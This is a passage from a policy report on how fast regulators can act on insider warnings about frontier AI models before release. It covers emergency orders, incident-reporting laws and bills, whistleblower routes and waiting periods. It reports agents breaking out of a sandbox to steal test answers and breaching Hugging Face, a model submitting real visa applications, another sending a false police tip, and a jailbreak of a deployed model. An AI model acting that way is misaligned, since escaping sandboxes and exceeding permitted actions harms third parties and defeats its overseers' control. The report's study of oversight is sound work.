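| Bard | Confidential: documents that Google hadn't sent | Yes | Not in the EU | No |
| Grok | Mostly public | Yes | Yes, with a new version due | No |
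| DeepSeek | Public | Yes, though the companies denied it | Yes | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | Confidential | Disputed | Yes | No, a business partner |

Authorities have acted quickly both on problems that everyone could see and on problems hidden from the public. The problems with ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek were public, and California's letter to xAI followed weeks of publicity about Grok's images. In the case of Fable 5, however, Amazon's report and the government's letter were both private, and outsiders learned of the jailbreak only after the model was no longer available. In Bard's case, only Google and the Irish regulator knew what Google had failed to send.

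In each of these cases, officials could check the central fact themselves in hours or days. The Garante could read ChatGPT's privacy notice and see that nobody checked users' ages. The Irish regulator knew whether Google's assessment had arrived. American officials could type Amazon's prompts into a model that was on sale and see the output. None of them had to obtain company records first, the step that takes the SEC and the FTC so long.

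An insider's confidential warning could pass the same test if it included something officials could reproduce, such as a list of prompts that defeat a safeguard, which is roughly what Amazon offered. A claim that managers ignored a bad result would still have to be investigated. Before a release, even the prompts may be of little use unless the authority already has access to the model, as CAISI does under its agreements with the leading developers.

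Amazon also had advantages that few engineers have. It was an investor and cloud supplier, not an insider, and it found the flaw in a public product. Sacks called the source of the report a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government. Jassy reached a cabinet member the same day he raised the matter, while an engineer with the same evidence would probably have started by filling in a web form.

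The power to act before hearing the company in full also helped regulators move quickly. The Garante's president and Lutnick could each issue an order with one signature, while the SEC and the FTC usually need a vote of their commissioners and then a judge for an emergency order. The Irish regulator needed a judge, but X conceded at the first hearing. Once an order is in force, delay hurts the company. OpenAI made its changes in 29 days and Anthropic in 18, whereas a company only answering a subpoena can keep selling its product while its lawyers negotiate.

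Every binding order in the table applied to a product that was already on sale. When an authority delayed something not yet on sale, as with Bard, Meta's training plan and apparently GPT-5.6, the developer agreed to wait without an order. This may reflect the law more than the authorities' preferences, since the GDPR lets them warn a company about processing it has only planned.

The pattern warrants caution for two reasons. This section includes only cases where authorities acted fast, and nobody can count the similar warnings that officials read and set aside. An authority might also have had an insider's help without disclosing it, although the public record is enough to explain each action without an insider.

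### What the haste cost

The urgent order against ChatGPT gave no reasons for its urgency, as the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino complained in a mailing-list message quoted by Benedetto (2023). The Garante's president had signed it alone on the ground that the board couldn't meet in time, although ChatGPT had been available in Italy for four months. Italians lost access to a popular product for four weeks, and the court annulled the later fine on jurisdictional grounds without deciding whether the Garante had been right about the law.

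Fable 5's suspension affected far more people, since Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions. The order targeted foreigners but also cut off Americans, and it locked some of Anthropic's researchers out of the models they were supposed to fix. In The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, University of California researcher Jimmy Goodrich called the order "not well thought-out" because it barred even Canadian and British staff from research. The new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

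The order's legal basis may be its weakest part. Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department took the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, and that Congress has been considering a bill to grant the department power over remote access. Rozenshtein thinks there is at least a plausible framework for the order. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn it, but Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June, so a court may never rule on the question.

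Speed also made it harder to tell a safety decision from a political one. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the blacklisting had been right. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, though an administration official told Axios that no other model reached Mythos's level. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) traces part of the difficulty to the lack of a published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions. Without one, an official can act in a day, but neither the developer nor an insider can know in advance what evidence would be enough.

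Hoefer also gives the best argument for acting before the facts are settled. Nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. The order against Fable 5 was at least easy to reverse, and it cost Anthropic less than three weeks of sales. An insider who wanted a similar order before a launch would be asking officials to accept that cost on less evidence than Amazon gave them.

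## Reporting deadlines, urgent insider routes and waiting periods

A law can get information to officials, or give them more time, before an investigation ends. It can require a developer to report an incident within days, require officials to deal with an insider's warning within days, or make a company wait while officials examine its plans. AI developers have reporting deadlines in California and the EU. No AI law or federal bill is known to make an authority judge an insider's warning by a fixed date, and neither the United States nor the EU makes developers wait before releasing a model.

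### Deadlines for reporting incidents

| Source of the duty | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
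| EU code of practice | Serious incident | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Commission could enforce the AI Act's underlying duty from August 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous behaviour or abilities, theft of weights, near-misses | US Commerce Department | 7 days | Bill introduced in summer 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incident, including loss of control | US Commerce Department | 72 hours | Bill introduced on 23 July 2026 |
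| White House task force | Incidents involving a developer's models | Federal officials | Immediately | Announced on 9 October 2026, with no stated penalty |

Under California's SB 53, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell law enforcement or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports and defines a critical safety incident in the same words as the California and New York laws.

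The EU code gives a developer two days to submit a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

All the fixed deadlines are much shorter than the 56-day median release interval. But they generally start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly may not have to report for months. If an engineer tells a manager about an incident that nobody else has noticed, the company can no longer easily claim that it didn't know, and the deadline may start to run.

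### Why the Hugging Face breach may not have counted

Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face under any of the three state laws. Three of the four categories in the laws' shared definition of a critical safety incident require actual harm, at least bodily injury, and nobody was injured.

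The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox and stole the answers to a test, which could count as deception, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task without trying to hide it. The condition about tests is arguably met, because this test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to satisfy, because the breach caused limited financial harm and was far from causing mass injury.

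They object that an official often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk to the public until someone reports the details. They want developers to report anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous ability or a security failure, even if it caused no harm.

OpenAI would probably not have disclosed this breach any sooner under a reporting deadline. It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, while even a 72-hour limit would have given it until 23 July. The state laws also require little more than the date and a short summary, and OpenAI's public account included more than that.

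A wider reporting duty would matter more for incidents that companies discover or disclose late. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website, one in May and the rest in August (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

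Most of the delay in the Philadelphia case came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A 15-day reporting deadline starting at discovery would have shortened the delay by a few days at most, and only if the tip was reportable. If an employee had read the model's logs in July, it could have been two months shorter.

### Bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, is the most useful of the federal bills for getting a warning before release. It would cover dangerous abilities as well as incidents, so a developer would have to report a bad test result even if the model had harmed nobody. The developer would have seven days to report after it knows of the problem or reasonably believes it exists. In the invented case of the engineer, the company would have had to report the test result to the Commerce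 Department by 8 March, a week before the engineer wrote to an authority and 35 days before the release.

The department would then have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and committee chairs, but only if the report revealed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. A report about a model still confined to a laboratory might not qualify. The bill also gives the department 30 days to pass on supplemental reports, which developers send as they learn more, and requires nothing of the department after that.

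Under the bill, government agencies could use a developer's report to enforce the reporting duty or to prevent a danger to public safety, but not otherwise to regulate the developer or bring a case against it. This limit is meant to make companies candid. Hoefer explains that they might otherwise hold back because a full report shows what the engineers knew and when, which a regulator or plaintiff would want to prove. The bill has no reporting channel for employees. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported the bill's introduction, and no later progress is known. If it is enacted, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which developers and models the law covers.

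The FRONTIER Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours and counts loss of control of a model as a reportable incident even if it causes no harm. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. Reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, through a confidential channel that the public, including insiders, could also use. But under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Under Secretary "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public. An engineer's warning could therefore go unread even though the company's report of the same event must be reviewed. California's SB 53 makes the same distinction.

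The FRONTIER Act would let officials do more with a warning than the other bill would. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety work continuously. If that organisation decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding, and a final order of up to 90 days.

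Unlike the emergency orders of 2023 to 2026, such an order could clearly apply to a model that isn't yet on sale, so an insider who convinced the outside assessors might get a binding order before the release. However, the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to decide, and the required finding covers only risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These orders would also become the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which might rule out another export-control letter like the one to Anthropic.

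The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing outside assessors, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. If Congress passed the bill at the end of 2026, developers might not have to hire one until mid-2028. At its recent pace, OpenAI would have made about ten more frontier releases by then.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft allowed 15 days for incident reports. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Its sponsors then split it into separate bills for different committees, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act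 was before the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. If enacted, the FRONTIER Act would override the incident-reporting duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

### The White House's demand for immediate reports

The Trump administration asked for faster reports than any of these laws require, but no statute backed the request. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the task force said that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported this. The task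 force called this a national security obligation, according to Aydogan, but named no penalty or means of enforcement.

Its leaders repeated the warning the following week, saying they would not tolerate "delayed notification". On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, took on the job of building a system for developers to report breaches and jailbreaks.

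On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and breaking through its operator's limits. The definition doesn't require harm, so the visa applications would probably count, and the agencies also want to hear about near-misses. This makes it much broader than the definition in the state laws, but companies can ignore it without penalty.

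By November the task force, which had earlier issued warnings, was urging agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and possibly longer, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report based on one by Bloomberg. Accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News says the aim is to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies hit by AI-driven attacks. Similarly, CNA reports that the task force's 12 November meeting discussed how banks, energy suppliers and other critical businesses could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

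An engineer who reports an unsafe practice at a developer loses nothing if the relief protects only victims, but if it also protects developers, the agency that receives the warning may be less willing to act on it for a year. Ferguson, who co-chairs the task force, would have to reconcile this advice with the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The task force also oversees the White House accord, a voluntary pledge on safety controls that six technology companies signed on 29 September. On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates for some of its promises, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and the companies should announce how they will check that models don't get into other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards for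 internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

If OpenAI keeps to its median interval, it will release its next frontier model around 12 January, between the two dates. An insider could take a concern about that model to the auditor or the internal team, if OpenAI has appointed them by then. The announced milestones include no deadline for answering such a concern.

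### The 21-day route in the intelligence agencies

Federal law sets deadlines for officials when the insider works in or for government. The fastest route is for the US intelligence community. Congress created it in 1998 so that employees and contractors could report an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees without leaking classified information. Urgent concerns include a serious or flagrant abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, but not disagreements about policy.

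The employee writes to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the committees with any comments. A credible complaint should reach Congress within 21 days. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, the employee may still contact the committees after telling the inspector general, but must follow the Director's instructions on how to do so securely.

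The engineer wrote to an authority on 15 March, so a 21-day period would end on 5 April, a week before the release. Congress would then have the complaint and could question the developer, but could not quickly order it to do anything.

The best-known complaint made through this route reached Congress 23 days late. On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer filed the complaint, which concerned President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible and passed it on after 14 days to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, who should have sent it to Congress by 2 September. He held it back after Justice Department lawyers advised him that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The committees received it on 25 September, 44 days after the officer filed it.

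The deadline still mattered, because the inspector general knew that it had passed and told the committees on 9 September that a complaint existed. Congress then pressed for the complaint. An engineer who writes to the FTC has no one in a similar position to help, because nobody outside the agency knows that the letter arrived.

In May 2025 an intelligence official filed a later complaint, about the then Director, Tulsi Gabbard. Congressional leaders did not see it until early February 2026. Her office said the 21-day limit applied only to complaints that the inspector general had found credible, which this one was not.

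### The Office of Special Counsel

The Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency, handles reports from most other federal employees about violations of law, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The office has 45 days to decide whether there is a substantial likelihood that the claim is true. If so, it refers the matter to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report back within 60 days. The employee can comment on the findings, and the office sends the report to the President and Congress.

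The two limits add up to 105 days, nearly two median release intervals. The Special Counsel can also give an agency more than 60 days. The first limit used to be 15 days. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the Special Counsel's office had met that limit in only about a quarter of the cases it examined. Congress later extended the limit to 45 days.

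A deadline alone evidently doesn't make an understaffed agency fast. But the referral's advantage over an ordinary tip is that the agency has to investigate and answer in writing once the office finds a claim likely to be true. The FTC doesn't have to give an engineer a written answer.

### What insiders at AI developers have

An OpenAI or Anthropic engineer can't use either federal route to warn about a commercial model. An engineer who works on a contract for an intelligence agency could use the urgent-concern route, but only to report a problem with the intelligence activity. But government staff who test the models could use these routes. A tester at the National Security Agency could go to an inspector general if they thought officials were hiding a classified result, and a tester at the Commerce Department could go to the Office of Special Counsel if managers suppressed a dangerous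 finding.

The EU comes closest to an equivalent for private-sector staff. Its AI Office promises to say within fourteen working days whether it can handle a report, but it doesn't have to decide by then whether the report is credible or send it to anyone.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to send any employee who uses its anonymous internal channel a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. The developer must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director the employee has accused. Monthly updates are frequent enough to arrive before many releases, but quarterly ones usually aren't.

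Federal bills on AI whistleblowers have focused on retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would let a punished employee complain to the Labor Department and go to court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. That deadline covers the retaliation complaint, not the employee's original warning about the model. The draft of the Great American AI Act also had a section protecting whistleblowers, but its sponsors left it out of the FRONTIER Act. Employees could report through the FRONTIER Act's confidential channel, but the bill wouldn't give them any new protection against being fired for doing so.

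### Waiting periods for mergers and drug trials

A standstill period is a fixed time during which a company may not proceed. With only a reporting deadline, a company loses nothing by launching its product while officials are still reading its report. A standstill gives officials a fixed time to review the report before the launch, even if they start slowly.

Large mergers in the United States have had a waiting period since the 1970s. The companies notify the FTC and the Justice Department, then generally wait 30 days before completing the deal. During that time the agencies can demand more documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may go ahead. To block a deal, the government still has to persuade a judge, which the FTC failed to do in the Microsoft case.

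A similar rule applies to the first trial of a new drug in humans. The sponsor sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal data, manufacturing details and trial plan, then must wait 30 days unless the agency clears the trial sooner. The FDA can block the trial with a clinical hold if it lacks enough information to judge the risk, even without proof that the drug is dangerous. Ireland's data protection regulator took much the same position when it objected to Google launching Bard without the required documents.

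| | Large merger | First human drug trial | Frontier model under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to wait | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start of the period | Companies notify the agencies | FDA receives the application | Developer offers access |
| Length | Usually 30 days | 30 days | Depends on what the developer agrees to |
| If officials do nothing | Deal can go ahead | Trial can start | Release can go ahead at any time |
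| How officials get more time | Demand more documents | Clinical hold | Ask the developer |

An insider's tip is more useful during a waiting period than in an ordinary investigation because officials already have the company's file, a team assigned to it and a reason to read quickly. If a laboratory worker tells the FDA on day 10 of a 30-day wait that the animal data omit several deaths, reviewers have 20 days left to check the claim against the application.

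A 30-day wait would take up more than half of the median interval between frontier releases, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce their number, because a developer could file while it was still working on the next model. If the 30 days had started on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed its concern about GPT-6 Astra, the model would have come out three days later. A wait that started only after the company had finished its tests would hurt it much more, since the median lead at the top of Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks.

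Deciding which models must wait would also be difficult, because developers release cheaper models between their flagships. Under the drug rules, a sponsor must wait 30 days before the first trial but can usually add later trials without waiting again. An AI waiting period might similarly apply only to models with a newly trained base or a new level of dangerous ability. But further training can give an old base new abilities, so officials would need a test to decide which releases were new enough to require a wait.

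### Voluntary testing under the June 2026 order

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a review of the most advanced models, which it calls "covered frontier models", but does not impose a standstill period. Austin and Barsky (2026) describe the framework as voluntary and note that the order gives the National Security Agency and the Treasury central roles. Converge Digest's *President Trump Orders AI Cybersecurity Push* reports that developers may give the government and trusted partners access before release, and that the order is not to be read as creating a licence or preclearance requirement.

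The government uses classified cybersecurity tests to decide which models the executive order covers. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the White House chief of staff helps make that decision, while several agencies with more technical expertise are only consulted. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, leads the programme that gives officials access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to it before the order, and xAI was among the companies that joined later (Insurance Journal, 2026).

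The White House kept the detailed framework secret. It showed the final text to companies in early August and let nobody scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Several questions remained open, including who reviews the models and how a developer knows whether its model is covered. One person told Axios that the government was in effect relying on companies to recognise when they had made a new frontier model. The framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before release.

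The time officials have had with a model has varied. They had Claude Fable 5 for weeks before its launch, but that was not enough time to find the weakness Amazon reported. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited launch, less than half the waiting period for a merger or a first drug trial.

An insider's warning could be very useful to the testers, because they may already have the unreleased model and could try a reported jailbreak at once. An engineer could also tell them what the company's own tests left out.

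Getting the warning to them is harder. The framework has no known channel for individual employees, and developers' staff may not know which agency is testing a model. October's voluntary practices include ways to report incidents and near-misses to three federal agencies, but they are written for the organisations that train and test the agents. An engineer could instead write to the Commerce Department, but would have to rely on someone forwarding the message. SB 53 would protect some California employees who did this.

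If the warning arrived a week before the release and the testers confirmed it the next day, they could not stop the release themselves. They could tell the developer, which might agree to wait, or alert Lutnick, who could try another export-control letter despite the doubts about his power to send one.

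## Whether any realistic processing time fits before a release

An authority can realistically question a developer before a release, but judging by past cases, it will rarely take binding action in time through its ordinary procedure. The SEC and some state attorneys general have first contacted AI companies in less than 56 days, the median interval between frontier releases. Binding action, mostly against other kinds of company, has usually taken at least seven times that interval. The table gives each authority's figures in days, with the number of release intervals in brackets.

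| Authority | First contact | Binding act | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 14–44 (0.3–0.8) | About 694 on average to first action (12) | About 1,100 on average (20) |
| FTC | 90–105 (1.6–1.9) | About 400–676 in cases against other companies (7–12) | None announced after 1,345 in the 2023 OpenAI case (24) |
| State attorneys general | 2–46 (under 0.1–0.8) | None known against a frontier developer | 1,742 in the Meta case (31) |
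| European Commission | 77–113 (1.4–2.0) | 105–718 under other digital laws (2–13) | 778–1,536 in competition cases (14–27) |

These figures are measured from different starting points. Of the first-contact figures, only the FTC's 105 days is counted from a complaint. California's two days are counted from when it opened its investigation of xAI, and the others from a public event, such as Hugging Face's disclosure. Officials have to sort and check a confidential warning before they can use it, so an insider would probably wait longer than the table suggests.

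The SEC figure of 694 days is its fiscal 2021 average of 22.8 months. The fiscal 2018 average of 25 months spans 13 to 14 releases. Both averages measure the time to the first enforcement action, which binds the company only if it settles or loses. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues, 2019) measures the time to the final outcome, using records of 12,861 formal investigations that the SEC closed between 2000 and 2017. The 3,948 that concerned listed companies took slightly over three years on average until staff closed the file, including those that led to no action.

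States can get to court much faster. Eight sued OpenAI 124 days after the 42-state subpoena, or about two release intervals, but a lawsuit binds nobody until a judge rules or the parties settle. The Meta case isn't over for Florida and New Mexico, which rejected the settlement, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

The Commission is unlikely to start with an order. Virkkunen said its first actions are always requests for information, according to ECO. Emergency orders from Italian and US officials took one to ten days, less than a fifth of the interval between releases, but they all applied to products already on sale.

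### The odds for a single warning

An authority acts in time if the insider's delay (D) plus its own processing time (P) is shorter than the pre-release window (W). Suppose a warning is equally likely to arrive on any day of the window. D is then spread evenly between 0 and W, and the authority succeeds whenever D is less than W − P. So the chance of success is

1 − P/W,

or zero if P is longer than W.

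| Processing time (P) | 27-day window | 56-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 48% | 75% |
| 28 days | 0% | 50% |
| 90 days | 0% | 0% |

The shorter window is the lowest estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The longer one equals the median release interval, so a developer would have that long only if it found the problem around the time of its previous release. The SEC took at least 14 days to issue its 2023 subpoena to OpenAI. The FTC ordered its chatbot study 28 days after Reuters published Meta's rules, and it took 90 days to send its demands in 2026.

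All three of those acts were requests for information, so even the 75% is only the chance that a request arrives before the launch. If one in three developers that received a request postponed the launch, the chance that a release changes would be 25%.

To have an even chance, an authority needs a window twice as long as its processing time. That means 180 days at the FTC's 2026 pace and nearly four years for a binding act at the SEC's average pace. Lengthening the window helps a fast authority much more than a slow one. If a waiting period added 30 days to a 27-day window, a 14-day step would succeed 75% of the time instead of 48%. A 28-day step would succeed 51% of the time instead of never, and a 90-day step would still always fail.

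The European Commission may have no time to use its formal powers before a release if it keeps to the view of the official quoted in Punto Informatico that it won't apply the AI Act's rules during testing. Virkkunen has described the law more broadly, saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. She also mentioned guidance to companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time that takes. If the guidance led developers to test earlier or for longer, every authority would have more time before a release.

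### What the formula leaves out

Officials can call a developer's safety team before they are able to send a formal demand. They might make that call within two or three days of a warning, and a three-day step would finish before the release 89% of the time in a 27-day window. The company could ignore the call, but it would at least know that officials were aware of the problem.

Warnings also probably don't arrive evenly. Staff often need time to find a problem, confirm it and see that managers intend to launch anyway, so reports may bunch towards the end. If they all came in the second half of a 56-day window, the chance of finishing a 14-day step before release would fall from 75% to 50%, and a 28-day step would never finish in time. Problems found early in training would raise these chances.

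The formula treats the processing time as fixed, but it varies from case to case, so an authority that is too slow on average may still occasionally act in time. The SEC's first contact with OpenAI took between 14 and 44 days. If the time is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the chance of acting before the next release is about 10% for a 27-day window, because some subpoenas would be quick. Using only the middle of the range, 29 days, the formula gives a chance of zero.

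Developers can also change the release date after they learn of a warning. If a step takes 28 days and the window is 56 days, the authority has a 50% chance of finishing before the release. That chance falls to 25% if the company brings the launch forward by 14 days, and rises to 75% if it delays the launch by 14 days. An official who persuades a company to wait two weeks therefore gains as much as one who finishes two weeks sooner.

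### Warnings about a practice

When an insider reports a continuing practice, such as shortened testing, the authority can still act usefully after the next release, but the developer may release more models under the old practice before it changes. On average, the number of these releases is the processing time in days divided by 56. A developer that changed its practice when it received a demand after 90 days would have made one or two releases in the meantime. One that held out until a settlement with the FTC would have made seven to twelve, and one that held out as long as Meta did against the states would have made 31.

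How much an order achieves depends on how long the practice would otherwise have lasted. Suppose a developer would have kept its tests short for five years, or about 33 releases. A binding order at the SEC's average pace would come after the first 12 releases and cover about 62% of the total. If the developer would have dropped the practice after a year, the order would come too late to affect any of the releases with short tests.

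AI developers often change their written policies in less time than a case takes, so an order requiring a company to follow a named version could be out of date before a judge signs it. Habits such as starting tests late can survive many policy rewrites, so a habit that an insider reports to an authority is more likely than a particular version of a policy to still exist when the case ends.

### Whether companies change while an investigation is open

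The table shows the days to formal steps, but a company may change its conduct as soon as it learns that officials are investigating it. The best evidence comes from SEC investigations, most of which the public didn't know about. Blackburne and colleagues found that only 19% of investigations of listed companies had become public by the tenth trading day, and 44% by the time they closed.

Four accounting researchers, including Terrence Blackburne and Bret Johnson, used freedom of information requests to identify 4,754 SEC investigations and compared how companies behaved during them. They expected behavior to change because, as Blackburne explains in *The Regulatory Observer Effect*, managers under investigation face a higher risk of detection and punishment. According to George Mason University's *Even if it goes nowhere, an SEC investigation will cost you* (2026), companies that knew they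 were under investigation cut back on the accounting estimates that help them hit performance targets. They also spent 9.2% less on research and development and 4.5% less on capital projects. Their chief executives were 39% more likely to be replaced, and their finance chiefs about five times as likely.

The changes were also strong among companies that never faced an enforcement action, which matters because Johnson estimates that only about 20% of SEC investigations end in a penalty. If an AI developer reacted the same way, an insider's warning could have an effect years before the SEC reached a decision, and even if the SEC took no action.

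But these companies changed their accounts, which are what the SEC examines. An AI developer under SEC investigation might take more care over its statements to investors without testing its models for longer. The fall in research spending is also hard to interpret, because a developer that spent less on research might delay its next model or might cut its safety team.

Some of the other changes look more like managers protecting themselves than reform. Holzman, Kim and Miller found in *Jumping Ship* that chief executives were more likely to leave in the months before an investigation became public, and that they found new jobs as easily as executives from companies that weren't under investigation. Blackburne and colleagues found no unusual share trading at the average company when an investigation opened. But officers at the companies with the worst outcomes, such as those that later restated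 their accounts because of fraud, sold far more shares than usual.

None of these studies was an experiment, either. The SEC chooses whom to investigate, and a company in trouble might have cut its spending and replaced its managers even without an investigation. Johnson leaves open whether the changes reflect cooperation, guilt or a new manager cleaning up.

The evidence from AI is thinner. OpenAI was facing the 42-state subpoena, Florida's lawsuit and the FTC's inquiry when it announced its training pause in September 2026, but its own agents had caused the incidents behind the pause, so it might well have paused without any investigation. Florida then tried to make OpenAI's caution legally binding. Its motion quoted Altman's remarks to the United Nations on the danger of training models that people might not be able to control, and asked the company to agree to the order Florida wanted,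 WPTV reports. If OpenAI had agreed, Florida could have had a binding order within days, but the company isn't known to have done so.

The intervals between releases give no clearer answer. The gaps before OpenAI's three frontier releases since the June subpoena averaged 69 days, compared with 52 for the five before. But part of that slowdown came from the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 at first and from the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has faced the same FTC inquiry since the summer, yet the gaps before its last three releases averaged 36 days, down from 59 for the six before.

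### Narrowing access after release

A warning that arrives too late to delay a launch may still lead a developer to limit who can use the model or what it will do. xAI restricted Grok's image editing weeks after the harm began, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with stricter safeguards.

When a launch is staged, as GPT-6 Astra's was, the authority has more time. For a warning about misuse by the general public, the window was at least 61 days instead of 27, running from OpenAI's statement of 7 August to the worldwide rollout of 7 October. In that window, a 14-day step fits 77% of the time and a 28-day step 54% of the time, but a 90-day step still does not fit.

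After a full launch, an order becomes less useful with each day the model is in use. If a developer sells a model for a year and misuse is equally likely on every day, an order 90 days after the launch would prevent about 75% of the misuse, and one after 694 days would prevent none. Misuse may be more common early on, because people who look for ways around a model's safeguards often start on the first day, and in that case 75% is too high.

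An order that names only one model also doesn't cover its successors, and the company will usually have released one or two by the time a 90-day order takes effect. Florida asked the court to restrict new models generally, which would avoid this problem but would require the judge to grant a broader order. Limiting access to a model does little about hazards inside the company, such as agents that break out of a test, or about models whose weights the company has published.

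### What a hasty order costs

Slow procedures also protect companies from mistaken or malicious warnings. In April 2026 the SEC disclosed for the first time how many matters it had closed without bringing a case. It closed 1,095 this way in fiscal 2025 and brought 303 stand-alone actions, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). By these figures, the SEC took no action in about 78% of the matters it finished, which is close to Johnson's estimate. Between 1992 and 2010, SEC staff closed about 45% of preliminary inquiries without opening a formal investigation.

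These shares suggest that an authority that issued an order on every promising warning would often act against a company it would later have cleared. They don't measure how many tips were false, because staff also drop cases when the evidence is weak, the harm is small or the agency's priorities have changed, as they did in 2025.

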